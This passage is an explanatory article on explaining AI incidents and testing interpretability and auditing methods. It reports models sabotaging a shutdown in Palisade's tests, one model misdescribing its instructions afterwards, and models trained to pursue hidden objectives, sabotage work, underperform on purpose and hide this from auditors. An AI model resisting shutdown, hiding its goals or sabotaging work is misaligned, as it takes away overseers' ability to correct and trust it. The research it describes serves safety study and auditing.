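There is no seahorse emoji, but in 2025 ChatGPT and other chatbots insisted that there was. When users asked for it, the chatbots often produced a wrong emoji, corrected themselves, and produced another wrong one, which Futurism called "stammering".

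Theia Vogel, a programmer, looked for the reason in an open Llama model with a technique called the logit lens. A model normally converts only its final state into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\, h_\ell(x),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses at the end. The highest scores show which token the model would choose if it stopped there, which gives a rough picture of how the answer forms.

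For a real emoji, the model builds a state that resembles the emoji's output vector. According to an explanation reproduced in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a model asked for a seahorse emoji combines "seahorse" and "emoji" in the same way, but no output vector matches because the emoji doesn't exist. The final step must still produce an output, so it selects an emoji with a similar vector. The wrong emoji becomes part of the context, and the model's next words are often an attempt to correct it.

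This account of the wrong emoji is convincing, but the logit lens only reads the model's state. One test would be to add an output vector for a seahorse emoji, made from the same combination, and see whether the model outputs it.

Why the models treated the emoji as real is much less clear. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes Vogel's suggestions that many people wrongly remember such an emoji and may have said so in the training text, or that the models may have generalised from the many sea animals that do have one. A proposal for a seahorse emoji was also rejected in 2018. Both suggestions are plausible, but testing them would require the training data.

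### Shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, caused a much more heated argument in July 2025. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes a test in which a model solves simple maths problems until a message warns that asking for the next one will shut down its computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Another OpenAI model, codex-mini, did so in 47 per cent of runs despite being instructed to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

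Many readers wondered whether the models had something like a will to survive. The researchers raised this as one hypothesis and found some support for it. Resistance to shutdown rose substantially in every model tested when they told the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again". But they warned that the models had probably recognised such a dramatic message as fiction. OpenAI didn't let outsiders read the models' chains of thought, and asking the models to explain themselves afterwards helped little. One model claimed that it had followed instructions to override the shutdown, when it had been instructed to do the opposite.

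#### DeepMind's reply

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models had received conflicting instructions, since a model that allows the shutdown can't finish its task. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team changed the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
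|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance that it might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Told that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The clearer instructions also stopped all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

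DeepMind counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts by Gemini to submit answers early or save its work. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The low figure in the first row therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown 93 per cent of the time.

The comparison between the second and third rows is still strong evidence. The clearest instructions produced no non-compliance in 1,000 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. Even at that rate, the formula for the probability of necessity gives at least a 98 per cent chance that a non-compliant run in the second row would have complied with the clearer version. However, DeepMind's edit also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Some of the improvement therefore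 came from explaining how to comply.

The last row is more informative about whether the models have a general drive to keep running. Such a drive should cause some resistance even when no maths problems are left, but all three models complied every time once the task was over. DeepMind acknowledges that a weak preference for survival could still exist, but this environment provides little evidence for it.

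Gemini's written reasoning suggested another influence. In 89 per cent of the non-compliant runs with advance warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume that the puzzle is to get the key anyway.

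#### Palisade's response and the remaining dispute

Palisade agrees that a drive to finish the task explains much of the behaviour, and says it never attributed the behaviour to a general will to survive. But it doesn't accept that ambiguity is the whole explanation. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time even when explicitly instructed not to. Models were also consistently less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is hard to explain by ambiguity because developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority.

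The prompt's wording matters a lot. DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than DeepMind's prompts. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small independent replication with o4-mini, which resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with one modelled on DeepMind's. Palisade had found a somewhat higher rate for the same model, 23.4 per cent, but the replication's sample was small.

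Another rewrite of the prompt worked nearly as well, but for a different reason. A commenter on Palisade's original post guessed that the models behaved as if they were still in training, with hidden software that would mark the task. So the commenter's prompt described a points system in which a model earned points for the task until a shutdown was announced, and after that only for shutting down. In 100 runs of each model, o3 and o4-mini never avoided the shutdown and codex-mini did once. Adding a line about never running again made hardly any difference, although it had made resistance more common under Palisade's prompts.

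One group removed the shutdown resistance by resolving an ambiguity, and another person removed it by appealing to an imagined grader. Both edits also very firmly order the model to allow the shutdown, and such an order could override confusion, an urge to finish the task or a mild wish to survive. The results therefore show only that the behaviour depended on the prompt. Telling the motives apart requires a more specific test, such as moving the shutdown to the end of the task.

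Some of DeepMind's critics thought "ambiguity" was the wrong word. One argued in a comment on the post that a model that prevents its shutdown to finish its work is reasoning exactly as people have long feared AI would, and that current models simply give more weight to explicit orders. A DeepMind researcher replied that a goal the user sets in the prompt is much less worrying than one the model carries from context to context, because users can add limits to the goals they set. The two mostly agree about what happened in the experiment but disagree about what it implies for cases where nobody thinks to add an explicit order.

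Neither Palisade nor DeepMind's team reports examining a model's internals. Palisade had no access to the internals of most of the models it tested. DeepMind's team specialises in interpretability and works for the company that makes Gemini, but its reply relies entirely on edited prompts and the model's written reasoning.

### Behaviours with several causes

In 2026, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues used the same black-box approach on open models in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, with two DeepMind researchers as advisers. In one test, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money and came across a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 35 per cent when the researchers removed the ethical content, and approached zero only when they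 also removed several other reasons for disclosure.

By the formula for the probability of necessity, the first edit shows only that the ethical content had at least a 46 per cent chance of being necessary in any one run. Some causes also had no visible effect until others were removed. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate noticeably once the researchers had removed several stronger reasons. Testing one change at a time would therefore have missed the country's effect.

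Kimi's behaviour also depended on the recipient. It disclosed the problem in 88 per cent of runs when the email was for the board but in only 23 per cent when it was for a regulator, which is odd if its only concern was to stop the abuse. Singh and colleagues conclude that they can sometimes find a simple, decisive cause, but that complex settings are much harder. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* adds that if a test contains conflicting instructions, an investigation will often stop at those and never reach the model's motives, which is roughly what happened with shutdown resistance.

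### Open models as stand-ins for Sydney

The conversations that made Bing's chatbot notorious are even harder to explain, because outsiders never had its weights. Researchers have instead looked for general mechanisms that make chatbots slip out of character.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) opens with Sydney and MechaHitler, but all its experiments use two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Much as Anthropic did for emotions, the researchers found a vector for each trait, such as "evil", by comparing a model's average activations in responses that show the trait and in responses that don't. Adding the "evil" vector makes the models write about unethical acts. The vector is also active before an evil response begins, so researchers can use it to predict the response. These experiments are good tests of the vector, but they don't test it on Sydney or MechaHitler.

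OpenAI's researchers could study emergent misalignment in the affected model itself. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) selected, from 2.1 million features, the 1,000 whose activation had grown most during training on bad advice, and steered GPT-4o with each one. Ten had an especially strong effect, and the strongest was one they call the "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misbehaviour, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions suppressed misbehaviour. The feature became more active even when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although behavioural tests still showed nothing wrong at that level.

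The toxic persona explains only part of the misbehaviour. Adding it led to more illegal advice but not to more factual errors, and none of the ten features alone reproduced the badly trained models' pattern of misbehaviour. OpenAI later found that restoring some of the features that had shrunk could also make those models behave well again.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in a study of four open models. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

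Wang and colleagues say their case was relatively easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it without much sampling, and had a copy of the model from just before a short period of training. Outsiders who want to explain Sydney have no earlier version to compare it with and no way to reproduce the conversations.

#### Long conversations

Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* comes closest to explaining a long episode. The researchers recorded the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) while the models played 275 characters, and found a direction in those activations that separates the usual helpful assistant from the other characters. In thousands of simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end while coding but drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature.

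In one conversation, Qwen began with cautious answers but later encouraged a user's delusions about having awakened it. The researchers reran the conversation with the same user messages but kept the activations within their normal range along this direction, and Qwen stayed cautious. A similar change stopped Llama from encouraging a distressed user's thoughts of self-harm.

This is the right kind of experiment for a long episode, because it goes back to a particular conversation and changes an internal state. But the user was another program, and the post gives examples but no estimate of how often a rerun without the intervention would have turned out well by chance. Keeping the user's messages fixed is also unrealistic, since a person who gets a cautious answer may write something different next.

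Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* applies the idea of drift to the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter whom GPT-4o convinced over several weeks that he had made a great mathematical discovery. It suggests that each flattering answer made the next more likely, but says it is hard to be sure that drift explains what happened.

The article makes a similar suggestion about Grok, which could read posts on X celebrating its earlier outbursts and may have been influenced by them. As evidence, the article notes that the version on xAI's own website didn't change. But the outdated instructions that xAI blamed also applied only to the bot on X, so this difference fits either explanation.

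Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose a general theory in which a model learns many characters from text and later training selects and refines one of them. The theory fits a lot of evidence, but it's too easy to apply to a single incident, because one can describe almost any bad reply as coming from the wrong character.

### What a stand-in can establish

An experiment on a substitute model can show that a mechanism is possible. Before the work on persona features, researchers could only guess that training a chatbot on bad advice about cars could make it broadly malicious by strengthening a persona it had already learned. Experiments have now shown something like this in several models. If the mechanism appears in models from different developers, it is also more likely to have existed in the original model, which is no longer available.

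The inference from a stand-in model to the original is much stronger if the stand-in leads to a prediction that people can check on the original. The glitch tokens are the best example. Researchers found suspicious tokens in open models, typed them into GPT-3 and saw it fail. But models with the same token list can differ in which tokens are under-trained. Land and Bartolo's test confirms " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

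Outsiders can at least repeat the prompt edits on a closed model that is still running. Singh and colleagues studied DeepSeek R1, an open model, and found evidence that self-preservation was not why it deliberately did badly on a maths test. Their main results also held for o3, which is closed. But in a later exchange with a critic, they said they were less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full chain of thought, and that they regretted how strongly they had phrased one conclusion.

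For Sydney even that is impossible. A stand-in can't show whether a given feature was active in Bing's model in February 2023, how likely the threat to Seth Lazar was, or whether a different search result would have prevented it. If a stand-in produces the same sort of threat, that is only weak evidence about what happened in the original model, since different mechanisms can produce the same words. Modern stand-ins were also trained on text written after February 2023, which probably includes many articles about Sydney, so one that threatens people in Sydney's style may be imitating the news coverage, something the original model can't have done.

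### Short outputs and long episodes

The most complete explanations are of errors that involve only a few tokens, such as a username that a model can't repeat, a choice between two numbers, or a single emoji. Investigators can reproduce these errors almost every time, so they can test dozens of ideas in an afternoon without worrying much about chance. The causes also lie mostly in the weights, so investigators can study any copy of the model and don't need the original conversation.

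Shutdown resistance involves a longer series of actions, but researchers can still produce it thousands of times from a prompt they wrote. They found changes that reliably remove it, but after more than 100,000 trials they still disagree about part of the cause. The Assistant Axis conversations are even longer, but the researchers had the weights and every word of the context because they had generated the conversations.

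None of these explanations concerns a long episode that happened once to a real person. An incident involving an open model would be the obvious one to try, if the user or operator had kept the full log. Outsiders could then rerun the same model, measure how often it misbehaves again, and cap or suppress its features at the point where the conversation went wrong.

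## Tests in which the cause was planted

There is no confirmed explanation of why Bing threatened Seth Lazar, so researchers can't use that incident to check whether a method of investigation finds the right cause. To get around this, they train a hidden goal or habit into a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. They call the exercise an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. The organisers know what they planted, so they can mark each answer right or wrong and compare tools by how often investigators using them find the right answer.

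### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known auditing game comes from Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published in 2025. Its model gives whatever answers it predicts a reward model (a network that scores answers during reinforcement learning) will score highly, even when the reward model is wrong.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the game, the organisers planted this objective in two stages. They first trained the model on text that included documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study supposedly found 52 preferences that all reward models share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others are dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The organisers then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal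 why.

The other five preferences help show whether the model learned to please reward models or merely picked up 47 habits, because only a model with the broader objective would be expected to act on those five. Anthropic has published a way to rebuild the model on the open Llama 3.3 70B. The company says that tests of generalisation show the model did take on the objective, and that the model withstands black-box attempts to expose it.

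*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier work on this game depended crucially on access to the training data. Anthropic adds that the interpretability tools that helped worked by leading investigators back to the misaligned training text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount a later experiment in which AI agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. They worry that a sparse autoencoder may essentially work as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. It may still have been useful for suggesting what to search for, but these results don't show that it could reveal the objective to someone without access to the data.

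### Replaying the game with AI agents

A human team can play a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can start fresh every time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability tools and training-data search won the 2025 game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Much of this gain could come from having more attempts, since five independent runs at 13 per cent would include at least one win about half the time.

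Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the game in 2026 to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. Their agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original paper. To win, the agent had to establish that the model it was studying knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the habits. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

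In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found text about "known reward model biases". The NLA's own training text did not include the invented documents, so the agent was not just searching the data indirectly through the NLA. This result is good evidence that reading activations can reveal a planted cause when the data is unavailable.

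However, the set-up made the diagnosis easier. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fake study. It could have used that knowledge to produce the diagnosis even if the activation did not encode it. The researchers also read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a later layer often named particular habits but did not mention reward models. Someone investigating an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to choose.

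The tools helped less when agents could search the training data. NLAs raised the win rate of agents that could search all of it, but not of agents that could search only the pretraining text, which included the fake study. The agents with less data did better. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, whereas agents with all the data assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text didn't reliably help in any condition. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

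### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming tasks. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it.

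Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. They report on their blog that models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts before this training, and about 2 per cent after the stronger method.

An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could chat with the model every time. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, which is a generous standard. The table gives success rates across all the models for the tools with a published overall figure.

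| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a second AI | 53.2% |
| Writing the opening words of the model's reply, with a second AI | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three techniques above without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
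| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the weaker method of discouraging confession. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points.

Part of the black-box tools' lead may come from the way the researchers planted the behaviours. One model praised the work of Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had the model write messages as a user, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions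 of the model. A cause that arose gradually over months of varied training might not leave such an obvious trace. The ranking of the tools also depends on the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in another game from 2025, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### When good evidence didn't help

Some tools produced the right evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap. For the model that faked solutions to programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder identified features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. With a model that was biased against AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but three other tools did better, with 14 or 15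 successes.

Agents also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue raw text, they never did. Other tools distracted them. Petri's transcripts helped them identify models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but made them worse at noticing a model's strong concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time on these false leads.

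*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had been trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and two were harmless. A human auditor, working with an automated one, classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one saboteur. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but its final report on the other two saboteurs left this out, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless versions. The human succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

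### The case for planted causes

The main advantage of planting a cause is that researchers can tell when an investigator's explanation is wrong. If researchers had steered Claude Mythos 5 towards honesty after its attack and it had confessed to a wish to harm PyPI's users, they might well have reported this as a discovery. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues could see that many such confessions were false, because they knew what they had planted.

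The other advantage of planting the cause is that researchers can run many tests. AuditBench comprises 11,648 investigations, with 16 runs for each combination of 56 models and 13 sets of tools. That is enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points between tools and to learn which kinds of model each tool suits. Notorious incidents are rare and differ in many ways at once, so a tool's success in one could easily be luck.

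### How an incident differs

In most auditing games, organisers plant one cause shortly before the test. Incidents often have several causes, and one cause can hide the effect of another, as happened in the tests of Kimi K2.5. For Mythos 5, Anthropic found no single root cause.

Games also differ from incidents in what the investigator has to find out. In a game, the investigator has to find what is wrong with a model and can hold as many conversations with it as the budget allows. An incident investigator already knows what the model did in one transcript and has to explain why. That makes it easier to think of possible causes but harder to choose between them.

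Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, offer some evidence that thinking of possible causes is the easy part of an investigation. They took four odd behaviours that NLAs had helped to explain, such as answering an English question in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, the NLA-based explanation was among a model's first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Four cases is a small sample, and the researchers who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. But if the finding holds more widely, incident investigators need tools for testing hypotheses more than tools for suggesting them.

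Planting a cause doesn't guarantee that researchers know why the model produced a particular output. The organisers of the 2025 game know what they trained into the model, but not why it put chocolate in a particular dessert. It may have done so to get a high score from a reward model, because it had learned the habit directly, or because any model would do the same with that request.

Organisers could narrow this down by running the same request on the model as it was before the planted training. Suppose, for illustration, that the altered model adds chocolate in 95 per cent of runs and the original in 60 per cent. The formula for the probability of necessity then gives a chance of between 37 and 42 per cent that a given chocolate dessert depended on the planted training. Most of the altered model's chocolate desserts would therefore have contained chocolate without that training.

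### From planted causes to natural ones

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that had done well in auditing games could help with behaviours that nobody had planted. They looked for surprising replies from open models, mostly to real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to find out which parts affected the replies. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30.

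They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. It answered 1,294 of these questions about Gemma, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools: an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. They also didn't help when the questions were about a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

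Karvonen and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a planted secret stands out. If a model is hiding a word, an investigator can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name. The tools nearly always picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The causal link was explicit in the NLA text for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

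This is the most direct evidence that success in auditing games may not carry over to incidents, though it has limits. Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. They also studied only behaviours that a prompt edit could explain, where investigators least need to look inside the model.

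Asking whether Mythos 5 privately represented its targets as real is closer to an auditing game, because the answer may have been in the activations but not in the text. Success in such games may therefore be a better guide for this question. Karvonen and colleagues are less hopeful, and regard a tool's failure on causes anyone can check as a bad sign for harder cases.

### How the planting affects the result

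An interpretability tool's score also depends on how the organisers planted the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, made 61 versions of two small models using seven training methods. Each version had one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still far easier to find in some versions than in others, and the order of difficulty changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model.

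More realistic planting often made the quirk harder to find. When the researchers worked the quirk into part of a model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, the resulting models were usually among the hardest to read. Quirks were harder still to find when the researchers copied them into a clean model by training it on replies from a model that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models trained directly and 16.3 per cent of the time in the copies.

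The tools also generally did best when they could compare a model with its version from before the cause was planted. Investigators of an incident rarely have an earlier version that differs only in the cause they are looking for. These experiments used models with about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. But the results are a good reason to distrust any score based on a single planted model, including the NLA result on the 2025 game.

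Few organisers have checked how natural their models are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a valid test model should show the planted behaviour reliably and remain as capable as the original model. It also compares what earlier work measured, including general chat ability and whether activations still look natural. The only measurement it lists for the 2025 game is the rate of the planted behaviour.

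Tools can also become too closely adapted to the tests. Developers used the same game to improve the agent that won 13 per cent of the time, and they warn that its result may therefore be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models. Both choices were sensible because good test models are scarce and expensive to make, but investigators cannot practise on a real incident first.

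Organisers could make these games much more like incidents and still know the answer. They could plant two causes that produce the behaviour only in combination, mix them into ordinary training, and withhold the earlier version of the model. Investigators would get the weights and one long transcript, and would have to explain a single action in it. The organisers could then check the answer by training versions of the model without each cause and resampling from the same point in the transcript.

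## How to score an explanation when the true cause is unknown

Nobody planted the cause of a real incident, so investigators have no known cause to check an explanation against. They can accept a wrong explanation because it sounds right, and interpretability tools sometimes produce convincing explanations when there is nothing to explain.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because they had tested a great many points without correcting for chance matches.

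The paper collects similar results from AI. Feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In one demonstration, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an older language model, predicted with some success whether sentences from film reviews were positive. A random network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, which a probe can use.

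The proposed remedy is to test every explanation against an explicit alternative. Researchers run the same analysis on comparison networks, such as ones with random weights or only partial training, and check whether the real model gives a clearly stronger result. If its result is stronger than those of all $B$ randomised networks, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 networks are enough to get below 0.05. The paper also recommends that researchers state how uncertain they are and report every explanation that fits the evidence.

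A good comparison for an incident is a nearly identical run of the same model that ended well. If the tool gives the same explanation for both runs, that explanation doesn't account for the incident. A random network is too easy a comparison, because it would output gibberish.

### Several explanations that fit

Better statistics can't help if the evidence fits more than one mechanism, a problem called non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that in small networks, several different circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour with no error, and a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds the same problem in real language models, where alternative circuits are common when the model is uncertain what to answer and less common when it is sure. This makes incidents harder to explain,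 because many involve something the model does only some of the time.

Motives raise the same difficulty. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after researchers inserted defamatory claims about Anthropic into the real ones. This looked like deception, but Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the claims for an attempt to hijack it, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts. The ten cases were chosen to make the post's point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

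Another proposed test cannot be passed by looking at behaviour alone. Two models each send money to an address that differs from a friend's by one letter. One has a hidden instruction to do so. The other is trying to pay the friend, but researchers have replaced the friend's address with the wrong one throughout its context. A good investigation should incriminate only the first model.

### Knowing how it ended

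Incident investigators know the outcome before they read the transcript, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was. An investigator who knows that an agent deleted a database will notice every careless remark that preceded the deletion, but may never check how often agents make such remarks without deleting anything.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) provides some evidence that explaining a failure afterwards is different from predicting it. Its dataset contains 62 runs in which AI agents failed at office tasks for a simulated online shop. In one test, a model read a whole run, with the failure already known, and proposed replacing a single action. In another, a supervising model monitored runs as they unfolded, before their outcomes were known. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the worst of five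 models at live supervision, with a gap of 14.5 points on the same runs. Hindsight may not account for all of the gap, because live supervisors could intervene only before irreversible actions.

Organisers could measure the effect of hindsight by giving some investigators transcripts that stop just before the critical action, mixed with similar ones from harmless runs. If these investigators can't tell which runs went wrong, the warning signs found by investigators who knew the outcome probably weren't very informative.

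### When a repair is evidence of a cause

Fixing a behaviour may not show what caused it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of repair on medical triage. They gave two small models 400 cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged only 65 of the hazards. But a probe trained on its activations, when given one hazardous and one harmless case, ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tried to make the models act on this information.

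| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B, a model with built-in labelled concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts in the same model | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising hazard features from a sparse autoencoder in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching in Qwen, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
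| Steering Qwen with a "truthfulness" vector, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last two methods are nearly the same. Both push Qwen's activations from their average on missed hazards towards their average on detected ones, but at adjacent layers.

The study probably overstates how much Qwen knew but failed to use. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only a case's source would therefore rank a hazardous case above a harmless one about 83 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The software that graded Qwen's answers also missed many warnings, and a refined version raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45 to 73 per cent.

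The results are still a reason for caution about treating a successful repair as evidence of the cause. Changing random concepts corrected more missed hazards than changing the relevant ones did. The version in the table also switched the hazard concepts off, which should have made the missed hazards even harder to detect. Someone who had studied only one missed case could easily have corrected it this way and concluded that they had found the cause.

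A failed repair is also hard to interpret. The sparse autoencoder found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but increasing the activations of the top 20 had no effect. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder may also have been poor, since nearly 1,500 of its features were active for each token, which is a lot for a sparse autoencoder.

A repair is therefore evidence of a cause only if it works better than a random change of the same size and leaves other behaviour mostly intact. Canale and Soulis use a control of this kind. They restore the agent's environment to its state just before the chosen step, replace the action, and let the agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of runs that continue from the same point with the original action. The best of 13 models gained 51.3 points over this control. But Canale and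 Soulis point out that an effective repair need not identify the original cause, because a late correction can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier.

### Five ways to score an explanation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model of the system, which researchers can judge by how well it answers questions. If $a(q)$ is the measured answer to a question $q$, $\hat{a}_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ implies, and $D$ is the size of the error, the explanation's expected error is

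$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(a(q), \hat{a}_e(q)\big)\right].$$

Researchers have to state in advance which questions they will use to score an explanation. For an incident, most of these will be about what the model would have done if something had been different. Researchers can measure the answers without knowing the true cause.

#### Predicting unseen variants of the context

Karvonen and colleagues score explanations by whether they help to predict the effect of a prompt edit. They count an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15. They leave out behaviours that occur in fewer than 30 per cent of replies and edits whose effects seem arbitrary. These rules make the scores reliable but exclude the rare and erratic behaviour that incident investigators often face.

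*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) sets a harder test, in which a model must predict the actual rate after the edit. In one set of examples, the true rate was 0 per cent in 1,608 cases and 100 per cent in only 328. Any score on such a test needs to be compared with a simple baseline, because a predictor that always answered 0 would often be right.

#### Predicting an intervention before anyone runs it

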